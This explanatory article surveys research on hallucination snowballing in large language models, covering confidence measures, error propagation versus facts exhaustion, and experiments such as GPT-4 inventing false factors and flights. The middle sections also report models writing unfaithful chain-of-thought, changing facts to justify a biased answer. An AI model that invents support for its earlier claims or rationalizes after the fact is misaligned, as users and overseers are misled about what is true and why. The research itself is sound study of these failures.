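# Hallucination snowballing and how preceding text affects confidence in the claims of a long answer

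## How a long answer is written and what confidence in a claim means

In hallucination snowballing, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) makes a false statement, or hallucination, early in a long answer and then adds more false statements that agree with it. In the best-known demonstration, a model wrongly says that a prime number is not prime and then lists factors that the number does not have.

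In one example from *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. All eleven statements in the answer were false, starting with the claim that he is an Irish architect. Later statements credited him with an architecture firm, a landmark tower and a "President's Award of Excellence in Architecture".

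The word "architect" may have caused the error about the award. Researchers call this error propagation, in which an earlier error makes later errors more likely. But the model may have picked up so little about Byrne in training that it would have got his awards wrong whatever came before. Facts exhaustion is a rival explanation of why the later parts of long answers tend to be worse. On this account, the model has by then already used the facts it knows best. A separate dispute is about whether to measure confidence in the award given the word "architect", without it, or in some way that allows for the doubt about it.

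### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the prompt and everything written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary decoding the software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product of these steps:

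$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\prod_{i=2}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The equation holds for any probability distribution over texts, so it does not by itself predict that answers get worse as they get longer. Once the model has written "architect", the word appears to the right of the bar in every later step. The procedure treats it the same way as the user's question and does not mark it as a guess. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the method's main structural weakness, because the model cannot undo an early error by itself.

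Some systems are less bound by the text they have already generated. Beam search keeps several partial answers and drops the less probable ones, and a system with an external checker can discard a bad passage and sample it again. Models that reason before they answer can reject a wrong idea during the reasoning, though they still write the final answer token by token. Any model can also correct itself later in the answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes such revision as routine, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* says that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer. Even when a wrong claim stays in the text, then, the model need not keep relying on it. How often models correct such claims is an empirical question.

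### What counts as a claim

Long answers mix true and false statements, so researchers split them into smaller units before checking them. *FActScore* (2023), a standard method for scoring long answers, splits them into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A plainer word for an atomic fact is a claim, a statement that a checker can mark true or false by itself. One sentence in an answer may contain several claims. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the checker finds supported. This measure ignores what the answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

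Splitting an answer into claims is less precise than the definition suggests. Fan and colleagues have the model do the splitting, and one extracted claim they mention, "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", still contains two facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the scoring: that support for a claim is beyond debate, that every claim counts equally, and that the reference source does not contradict itself.

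"By itself" is the weakest part of the definition. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by an American football figure and a swimmer. A paragraph that treats them as one man can still score 100%, because Wikipedia supports each claim about one Dick Hanley or the other. A claim therefore needs enough context to identify its subject, but not so much that it repeats an earlier error. If an answer has wrongly called Rory Byrne an architect, "Rory Byrne won an architecture award" is a fair claim to check, but "The architect Rory Byrne won an award" repeats the mistake.

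### Conditional, isolated and marginal confidence

Let $c_i$ be the $i$-th claim of an answer, and let $h_i$ be the preceding text, or prefix, which is everything the model has written in the answer before that claim. Let $\text{conf}$ be any score between 0 and 1 that is meant to measure how likely a claim is to be true. There are several ways to get this score, including using token probabilities and asking the model. Whichever is used, "confidence in claim $i$" can mean three things.

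Conditional confidence is $\text{conf}(c_i \mid x, h_i)$, the score given the preceding text. Token probabilities are conditional by default, because the model computes each one given the text before it. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how this can mislead. Gemma 7b, a small Google model, was asked which language that is not official in the United States has the most speakers worldwide. It began with "Spanish", which led to a wrong answer. That first token had a low probability, but every token after it had a high one, so the answer as a whole looked far more certain than its opening was.

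Isolated confidence is $\text{conf}(c_i \mid q_i)$, where $q_i$ is a question about the claim, asked in a fresh session without the preceding text. When Fan and colleagues asked Llama separately for Byrne's profession, one of the three replies was "architect" and the other two were "civil engineer".

Marginal confidence averages over the different texts that could have preceded the claim, each weighted by how often the model would write it:

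$$\sum_{h} p(h \mid x)\,\text{conf}(c_i \mid x, h)$$

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the law of total probability to derive a two-case version, in which the previous step is either true or false. Suppose the model calls Byrne an architect in 60% of its answers, and an architecture award follows in 70% of those and in 1% of the rest. (The 60% is based on the data, but the other two figures are made up.) Once the model has written "architect", its confidence in an architecture award is 0.70. The marginal confidence is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.42. The conditional score is higher because it leaves out the doubt about the profession. The first claim of an answer has no preceding text to average over, so the two scores are the same.

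In practice nobody can sum over every possible prefix, so a common substitute is sampling agreement, the share of new answers to the same prompt that support the claim. The model writes a new beginning for each answer, so this share roughly estimates the claim's marginal probability. Of the five answers Fan and colleagues sampled about Byrne, three supported "architect" and only one mentioned the President's Award.

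The literature does not clearly separate these meanings. Vazhentsev and colleagues derive a marginal probability, then describe it as the chance that a statement is correct without considering any context, which is closer to isolated confidence. The two can differ considerably. A model that usually opens a biography with the same wrong profession will show high sampling agreement on it, but may still answer inconsistently when asked for the profession alone.

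The Byrne case also shows how little one example can settle. When Llama was asked in a fresh session what award Byrne had received, two replies gave the Royal Gold Medal in architecture and one gave a medal from the Irish architects' institute. None repeated the President's Award, so isolated confidence in that claim is about as low as three replies can make it. Yet all three replies gave architecture prizes, even though the false biography was not in the context. A snowballed hallucination, in the strict sense, is a false claim that supports an earlier error and that the same model rejects when asked about it separately. The award meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because the model dropped this prize but kept the wrong profession, which suggests that at least part of the mistake was present before it wrote the biography.

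### Calibration and ranking

A score can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct claims: of the claims scored at 0.8, about 80% should be true. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, give the standard formula, which sorts $N$ claims into bins $B_j$ by their confidence and averages the gap in each bin between accuracy and mean confidence:

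$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Ranking depends only on whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A model that gave every claim a confidence of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores wouldn't help an editor find the false claims.

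The choice of which claims to compare matters a great deal. Pooled ranking compares claims across many answers, while within-answer ranking compares only claims from the same answer. Suppose an answer about a famous person has nine true claims and one false one, all scored at 0.9, and an answer about an obscure person has two true claims and eight false ones, all scored at 0.4. Within each answer, the scores don't separate true claims from false ones, so AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the twenty claims raises AUROC to about 0.85, but only because the answer about the famous person has both higher scores and a larger share of true claims.

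*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) makes this objection to figures pooled across the parts of a test set, and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses inside the groups. Pooling can even reverse the order in which two methods rank within every part. Amit and colleagues, who call pooled ranking "macro" and within-answer ranking "micro", tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices. For individual units, such as one number in the matrix, many models had a within-answer AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Facts about people may behave differently from these tasks, but a high pooled figure is still weak evidence that a score can find the false claim in a given answer. Within-answer AUROC is undefined for the Byrne biography, because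 it has no true claim to compare with the false ones.

### Independent errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that token-by-token generation is doomed for long answers. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the formula from his slides, in which an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$ if each token has an independent chance $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* adds that a small fraction of the tokens largely determines whether the answer is correct.

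The calculation makes more sense for claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, regardless of whether the others are true, the chance that a 50-claim answer contains no false claims is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are true | Expected factual precision | Chance that the last claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 2% |
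| 50 | 36% | 98% | 2% |
| 100 | 13% | 98% | 2% |

The probability that every claim in a long answer is correct can fall sharply without any snowballing. If claim 50 is no more likely to be false than claim 1, the fall comes entirely from requiring more claims to be correct at once.

At a given overall error rate, snowballing leaves more answers free of errors than independent errors do. If 2% of claims are false, but they all fall in one answer in fifty that is false from start to finish, like the Byrne biography, then 98% of answers contain no errors. Interactions between errors can also change how accuracy declines with length. In the model of interacting token errors in *How Focused Are LLMs?* (2025), whole-sequence accuracy stays high for short outputs and then drops sharply past a certain length. Clustered errors don't prove snowballing, because an obscure subject would make all the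 claims in an answer less reliable without any of them affecting the rest.

A better quantity to watch is the error rate of each claim at its own position. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate the two measures in a task where the model keeps a running sum. Task accuracy requires every step so far to be right, while step accuracy asks only whether the latest update was correct, even if the total it started from was wrong. (Claims get no such allowance. An architecture award that follows sensibly from "architect" is still false.)

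Even a rising error rate leaves the cause open, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a simple model that shows why. Let $q_t$ be the chance of failure at step $t$ after the text the model really wrote, and $q_t^{\text{clean}}$ the chance if everything before it had been correct. Then, roughly,

$$q_t \approx q_t^{\text{clean}} + c\sum_{j<t} q_j$$

where $c$ is the effect of earlier errors. If the clean rate is 2% at every step and $c$ is 0.02, the failure rate at step 50 is about 5.3%. But a clean rate that climbed from 2% to 5.3% because the later claims were harder would draw the same curve with $c$ at zero. That is what facts exhaustion proposes. The reverse can happen as well, with easy claims at the end hiding a real effect of earlier errors. The paper offers the recurrence as a qualitative picture and does not fit $c$ to data.

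Telling these apart requires changing the earlier text and checking whether the error rate of the later claims changes. Sinha and colleagues did this by rewriting the history of the running sum with a chosen share of wrong totals, while keeping its length and the difficulty of the next step the same. An older hint comes from *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), which found that the model was more accurate and more confident on the last digit of a result when it had correct earlier digits in front of it. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers that go into it, so the model didn't need the earlier digits to work it out.

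For Rory Byrne, the test would be to replace "architect" with "car designer" in the opening sentence and count how often the model's answer still includes an award he never won. But this change both removes an error and adds a true fact, so an opening that leaves out his profession would be a fairer baseline.

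## The view that models defend their early errors

The best-known case for error propagation comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered "No" and gave the false justification that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

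Zhang and colleagues infer that GPT-4 gave the false factorisation because it had already answered "No", not because it lacked the relevant knowledge. An explanation normally follows a "No", and the only one that fits here is a list of factors. Saying that a model "defends" its error is shorthand for this and doesn't imply a motive. It assumes only that the model is more likely to continue with text that agrees with what came before than with text that retracts it.

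### Answering before working

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" predicted snowballing on questions that meet two conditions. The first is initial committal, meaning the prompt leads the model to state its answer before explaining it. The second is that the problem is inherently sequential, so a model can't solve it in the single step that produces "Yes" or "No".

The models almost always committed to an answer at the start. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of its answers, and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, did so in 98.40%. Many of the other answers committed within a few words, as in "There is no record of a U.S. Senator".

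The argument about sequential problems comes from computational complexity theory. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps of work it can do per token. Zhang and colleagues rely on a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with limited numerical precision cannot solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰ while producing a single token. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

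Deciding whether a route exists in a network is at least as hard as every problem in another class, L, which contains the problems a computer can solve with very little working memory. If one step were enough to decide this, TC⁰ would contain all of L, and most complexity theorists doubt that it does. The result for primes is weaker, because testing for primes can be in TC⁰ only if it is also in L, and whether it is in L is an open question.

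So a model that answers such questions in its first token must sometimes get them wrong, and any explanation that fits a wrong answer will contain something false. But according to a footnote in the paper, the theorem applies only to inputs above some level of difficulty, which is left unspecified. There are only 2,262 primes below 20,000, and a large model could in principle memorise them. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about senators, the subject of one of the three tests. For questions of the size that Zhang and colleagues used, the evidence that one step is too few is that the models did badly.

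### Three sets of 500 questions

Each set has 500 yes/no questions with the same correct answer throughout:

- **Primes.** Is this number prime? All 500 numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer is always "Yes".
- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The answer is always "No".
- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, is there a series of flights from one city to another? The answer is always "No".

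Zhang and colleagues chose questions with fixed correct answers so that every mistake would produce a claim they could check. A model that wrongly calls a number prime doesn't need to add anything, but one that wrongly calls a number composite will usually name factors. In one flight question, GPT-4 wrongly found a route from city F to city I and listed five flights. Four were among the flights given in the question, but the fifth, from K to G, did not exist and joined two unconnected parts of the network.

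The researchers then asked the same model, in a new session, about the false supporting claim in each wrong answer. (Isolated confidence is based on the same kind of question.) They counted the claim as a snowballed hallucination if the model rejected it and as an ordinary hallucination if the model accepted it. GPT-4, for example, accepted the claim that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College. On a conference poster, Zhang, Press and colleagues use "snowball rate" to mean the share of false claims that the model rejects.

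GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 39.87% for ChatGPT. When asked separately about the false claims it had made to support its answers, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. Of GPT-4's 1,500 answers, 1,086 contained a false supporting claim that it later rejected in this way. GPT-4 reversed a wrong answer in only a few cases.

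For the later conference version, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024), Zhang, Press and colleagues added Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat and reran the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2024. In the table, the first figure is the share of questions the model got wrong, and the second is the share of false claims it later rejected.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
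| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 2023 | 82.0% / 96.6% | 67.8% / 36.9% | 30.6% / 68.6% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 88.4% / 94.3% | 74.8% / 92.5% | 87.0% / 74.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 97.4% / 97.3% | 49.6% / 86.7% | 53.0% / 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 97.0% / 95.7% | 94.6% / 99.4% | 74.2% / 77.1% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76.2% / 93.4% | 98.8% / 96.8% | 52.6% / 90.1% |

Some of the senator figures contain errors. ChatGPT rejected 98 of 153 claims in 2023, which is 64%, not 68.6%. The 77.1% for 2024 is based on 471 mistakes, but the paper gives the total as 371 elsewhere. Neither error changes the overall result. However, the averages obscure a large exception. In 2023, ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factors, so by the paper's own definition most of its errors about primes had not snowballed.

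### Reasoning first, temperature and beam search

If these errors come from answering too early, asking for the reasoning first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, and the average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4 and from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT. Neither model made any mistakes on the questions about senators. Most of the remaining errors still snowballed (55 of 58 for GPT-4 and 123 of 141 for ChatGPT). In one of these, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when only two did, and then listed a third that did not exist.

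The instruction did nothing for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose average error rate stayed at about 67%. It also worked much less well when Zhang and colleagues put three problems into one question, such as asking whether any of three numbers is not prime. GPT-4 got 70.4% of those prime questions wrong. If it had made independent mistakes at its single-number rate of 7.4%, it would have got about 21% wrong. Zhang and colleagues read through the answers and found models committing early again. (One number in their printed example, 2171, is 13 × 167, so that question at least does not have the answer they intended.)

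Raising the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's average error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7%. Beam search left the average error rate unchanged, even though it can drop a partial answer that started badly. OpenAI did not offer beam search, so Zhang and colleagues could test it only on Llama, with ten partial answers at a time. The error rate fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on primes but rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on senators. Beam search favours the text that is most probable as a whole, and a wrong answer with a fluent explanation can be very probable.

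### Exposure bias

Zhang and colleagues link their result to exposure bias, an older account of why generated text goes wrong. In standard training, a model learns to predict each token of a human-written text $y^*$ from the human-written tokens before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i^* \mid x, y_1^*, \dots, y_{i-1}^*)$$

When a model generates an answer, the earlier tokens it conditions on are its own. If one of them is a mistake, the model has to continue from a kind of text it may never have seen in training, and another mistake becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang and Sennrich's work on machine translation and Arora and colleagues' work on open-ended text as earlier evidence of errors compounding this way.

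Exposure bias alone predicts that a mistake will lead to more mistakes of any kind, which is closer to self-conditioning than to snowballing. It doesn't explain why the new mistakes should be consistent with the old one. Zhang and colleagues suggest a further reason, which is that published text leaves out the revisions people make to their drafts, so training data rarely contains a wrong statement followed by its correction. They propose training on examples that contain a wrong solution, an apology and then the right solution. The premise of exposure bias is also weaker for current models than it was for translation systems, because reinforcement learning scores a model on answers it wrote itself.

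### Does rejecting a claim show knowledge?

Every claim that counted towards the snowball rate was false, so a model that answered "No" to everything would have a snowball rate of 100%, even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. A control would be to ask about true claims as well, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9685. If $r$ is the share of false claims a model rejects and $f$ is the share of true claims it rejects, then $r - f$ measures how well it tells them apart. GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims, which would be strong evidence that it can recognize them if it rejected only 5% of true claims, but very weak evidence if it rejected 80%.

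Zhang and colleagues report no such rate. The senator check comes closest, because it also includes the question of whether the named person represented the state, and the correct answer is often yes. GPT-4 answered "Yes" to that question in both printed examples, but they don't give a count.

Later work shows that the worry is real. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions by whether a model had the relevant knowledge, then asked them in yes/no form. When GPT-4o lacked the knowledge, it was 27 percentage points more accurate on questions whose answer was "No" than on those whose answer was "Yes". When it had the knowledge, the gap was 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the gap was 83 points without the knowledge and 34 with it. Mistral-7B had only a small gap when it lacked the knowledge. *Large Language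 Models are Skeptics* (2024) describes a similar tendency to deny true statements about a text in the prompt, which is the form the flight check takes.

The separate question is meant to distinguish a knowledge gap from a snowballed error, but if a model tends to say "No" when it doesn't know, this check will count some knowledge gaps as snowballing. Song and colleagues found that this tendency shrank when the model had to choose between two full statements instead, so repeating the test in that format could avoid much of the problem.

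However, a general habit of saying "No" can't explain the results. GPT-4 wrongly said "Yes" to 88% of the flight questions and 87% of the senator questions, then said "No" to most of the claims it had used as support. The habit would have to apply to the short follow-up questions but not the long ones. ChatGPT also accepted nearly two-thirds of its own false factors.

The result is least secure for the primes, because "No" is both the original mistake and the answer taken to show that the model recognizes it. A model that leaned towards "No" on any question about a large number would deny that 9677 is prime and also deny that 13 divides it. Between the two runs, GPT-3.5's error rate on primes rose from 67.8% to 94.6%, and the share of false factors it rejected rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. It may have leaned more towards "No" in the second run, which would produce both changes.

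The flight questions give the best evidence because the model can look up the answer to the follow-up question in the prompt, without relying on stored knowledge about the claim. Even so, the fresh session both removes the earlier text and simplifies the task, since looking for one flight in a list is easier than finding a route. The flipped-first-sentence experiment in the next section changes only the opening.

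### One correct answer per set

If every question in a test set has the same correct answer, accuracy can't distinguish ability from a default guess. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* made this objection to an early version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested models only on primes. A later version of the paper added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. It found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite.

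Chen and colleagues' revised paper tests two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 500 primes from the snowballing study and 500 composites. When asked for only a "Yes" or "No", the models were 50.5% to 60.4% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that models of the time could not reliably test for primes in a single step. But it also means that GPT-4's 75% error rate on primes mostly reflected a tendency to guess that numbers were not prime.

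The gains from step-by-step prompting are open to the same doubt. GPT-4's error rate on primes fell to 7.4%, but a model that switched its default answer from "not prime" to "prime" would show the same improvement. In the answers examined in the blog post, GPT-4 listed the possible divisors and then declared the number prime without dividing by any of them. Chen and colleagues found real gains on their balanced set, where step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of GPT-4's March version from 59.6% to 84.0%, though many of their composites were easy ones such as 16450. Likewise, a model would get a perfect score on the senator questions by answering "No" every time.

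Chen and colleagues also describe a case that the commitment view does not predict. When asked to think step by step about whether 17077 is prime, the March version of GPT-3.5 first wrote "No", which was wrong, then worked through the steps and concluded that the number is prime. They say this model tended to put "No" first, but they don't report how often its reasoning then reached the opposite conclusion, so the case shows only that a wrong first word doesn't always decide what follows.

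Even where the later text agrees with the error, something other than a drive for consistency may explain it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations, in which certain words in the context make others more likely. In its example, mentioning *The Lion King* strengthens the link to Elton John. On this account, "not prime" makes a multiplication sign more likely in much the same way, without any separate tendency to support earlier statements. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in the primes example because both predict the same text.

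### Newer models

The March 2024 rerun appears to be the latest direct repeat of the three tests. By default, neither model in it reasoned before answering, and nobody seems to have published results from the full test, with its separate-session check, for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Several related experiments suggest what the results might be.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested models on a task similar to the flight questions, finding paths through networks. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did far better than ordinary ones, with near-perfect scores on the easier networks, and invented far fewer connections. Their performance still dropped once the search became hard enough.

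Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, accounted for the habit of saying "No" by asking 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. A pair might ask whether film A came out later than film B, and whether B came out later than A, so the correct answer to exactly one of them is "Yes". They counted the pairs in which a model favoured the same answer to both questions and that answer matched its general lean on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. In many of these pairs the model changed its facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

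That looks a lot like snowballing, except that these models wrote their reasons before their answer, so the false release date can't have been a response to a wrong answer already written. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. They allow that the order of the question might change which facts a model recalls, but in some pairs the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. So models can produce false support for a conclusion they have not yet written, and in such cases removing the preceding text would not remove the error.

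Arcuschin and colleagues also ran a version of the separate-session check on hard mathematics problems. They took correct answers that rested on an illogical step and asked the model about that step in a new conversation. The strongest models, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified as clearly illogical some steps that they had written themselves. Models after GPT-4 can therefore still write steps that they classify as wrong when asked separately, though here the illogical step led to a correct answer and did not support an earlier mistake.

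More direct evidence for commitment comes from work in which the model is given an answer and must write the reasoning that leads to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that seeing the answer leads models to justify it instead of deriving it, and that telling them to disregard it makes the problem worse. However, the model did not produce the answer itself in this setting, and the answer may well be correct.

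*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because 74% of the claims that followed a supported one in the smallest model were unsupported, so its ratio could not exceed 1.35. But the difference in percentage points also grew, from about 6 to about 21.

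Chakrabarti restricted the comparison to answers that contain both kinds of claim, to rule out subjects about which the model knows nothing. Neighbouring claims may still both be wrong because they cover the same obscure part of a subject's life. He also adjusted the model's token probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, even though the first error stayed in the text. The adjustment used a stronger model's probabilities at every step, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's better knowledge.

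The 2023 test applies much less to a model that reasons before it answers, because the first word no longer has to be the answer. An early error in the reasoning could still lead to more errors, as GPT-4's "No" did and as ChatGPT's invented third flight shows. In a biography, no reasoning comes before the first claim unless the model plans or checks the facts beforehand.

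## The view that models run out of reliable facts

A 100-word biography has room for little more than a person's profession, nationality and main achievements, while a 500-word one also needs details such as schools, relatives and the dates of minor appointments. Fewer texts mention these details, so a model has had less chance to learn them and is more likely to get them wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues call this facts exhaustion in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). They conclude from experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o that it is the main reason longer answers are less accurate, and that error propagation plays only a small part.

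Facts exhaustion needs no link between one claim and the next. If claim $t$ has a chance $p_t$ of being true, whatever the other claims say, the expected factual precision of an answer with $n$ claims is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

This average falls as the answer gets longer, provided the model tends to put its safest claims first.

### How much accuracy falls with length

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Peace of Westphalia. They changed only the number of words requested. Their checker compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and, if the page doesn't support it, with the results of a Google search. On a sample of 786 claims, the checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.31% of the time, compared with 69.97% for FActScore.

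The factual precision of GPT-4o's biographies was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found that later sentences were also less accurate in answers from several other models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus.

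These averages cover the whole answer, so they do not show where accuracy falls. If the longer biographies simply added to the shorter ones, with the same number of claims in every hundred words, the second hundred words would be about 89.9% correct and the next three hundred about 89.4%. Almost all of the fall would then come right after the first hundred words. This estimate is rough, because GPT-4o wrote a new text for each length. Figures by sentence from another of the experiments look similar, with 97.08% for the first sentence, 92.01% for the second and 90.79% for everything after the first. These numbers look more like a few very safe facts followed by claims of fairly steady accuracy than the slow decline that "exhaustion" suggests.

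The paper's main example is also less clear than it seems. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, falsely claimed that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. But the 100-word and 500-word biographies both dated his term from February 2010. The model had not run out of that fact, since it gave the date at those two lengths and missed it at the three in between. Kakru's earlier appointment to the Jammu and Kashmir High Court fits the theory better. The three shortest biographies put it in 1997, the 400-word one on 7 March 1994 and the 500-word one on 7 July 2000, which looks like guessing.

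### Whether errors come in runs

If errors spread, a false claim should tend to have other false claims after it. Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in a biography 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported, then measured how well the marks predicted later ones. The autocorrelation at lag $k$, which compares claims $k$ places apart, is

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

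where $N$ is the number of claims and $d_t$ is the mark of claim $t$ minus the average mark in that biography. For GPT-4o, $r_1$ was about 0.1 and the coefficients at longer lags were close to zero. The researchers got about 0.10 at lag 1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with nothing noticeable beyond it.

When claims are marked 0 or 1, $r_1$ is roughly the difference between the error rate after a false claim and the error rate after a true one, so a value of 0.1 means a gap of about 10 percentage points. Even if earlier errors caused the whole gap, removing their effect would lower an overall error rate of 9.5% only to about 8.6%. The effect would also reach its full size within a claim or two, so it could not explain a decline over hundreds of words. This is a strong argument against error propagation as the main cause. The value of 0.1 may even overstate the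 effect, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and one mistake can produce two false claims when the checker splits that sentence up.

However, the formula subtracts each biography's own average, so it can miss an error that spoils a whole answer. The eleven marks for the Rory Byrne biography in the first section are all 1. Every difference from the average is zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Changing one mark doesn't help much. Take an answer of eight claims in which only the first is true:

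$$0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1$$

The average is 7/8, so the first claim differs from it by −7/8 and each of the others by 1/8. At lag 1 this gives

$$r_1 = \frac{-\tfrac{7}{64} + 6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{64}}{\tfrac{49}{64} + 7 \cdot \tfrac{1}{64}} = -\frac{1}{56} \approx -0.02$$

Seven false claims in a row produce a coefficient just below zero. If the first four claims were true and the last four false, $r_1$ would be about 0.63, so the measure can detect an answer that goes wrong halfway through. It is weakest when the errors start at the beginning, as when a biography opens with the wrong profession.

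Subtracting the average is still sensible, because it stops obscure subjects from making errors look linked. But it also hides the effect of an opening error that leads to errors throughout the answer. Since more than 90% of GPT-4o's claims were correct, answers like the Byrne biography must have been rare. But even if only 5 biographies in 100 were false from start to finish, they would account for more than half of a 9% error rate.

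### A false first sentence

A more direct test is to put an error into the answer and see what follows. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each biography and had a model change a fact in it. Harrison Ford's birth date, for example, changed from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o then continued from either the original sentence or the changed one.

| First sentence used | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all sentences after the first |
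|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Changed | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The changed sentence was about 14 points less accurate, but the next sentence was only half a point less accurate, and the rest of the biography was slightly more accurate than before. This improvement probably means little, because GPT-4o made fewer claims after the changed sentence (58.6 on average, compared with 60.4), and leaving out a doubtful detail raises precision. After one changed sentence, for example, it left out a birth date it had originally got wrong.

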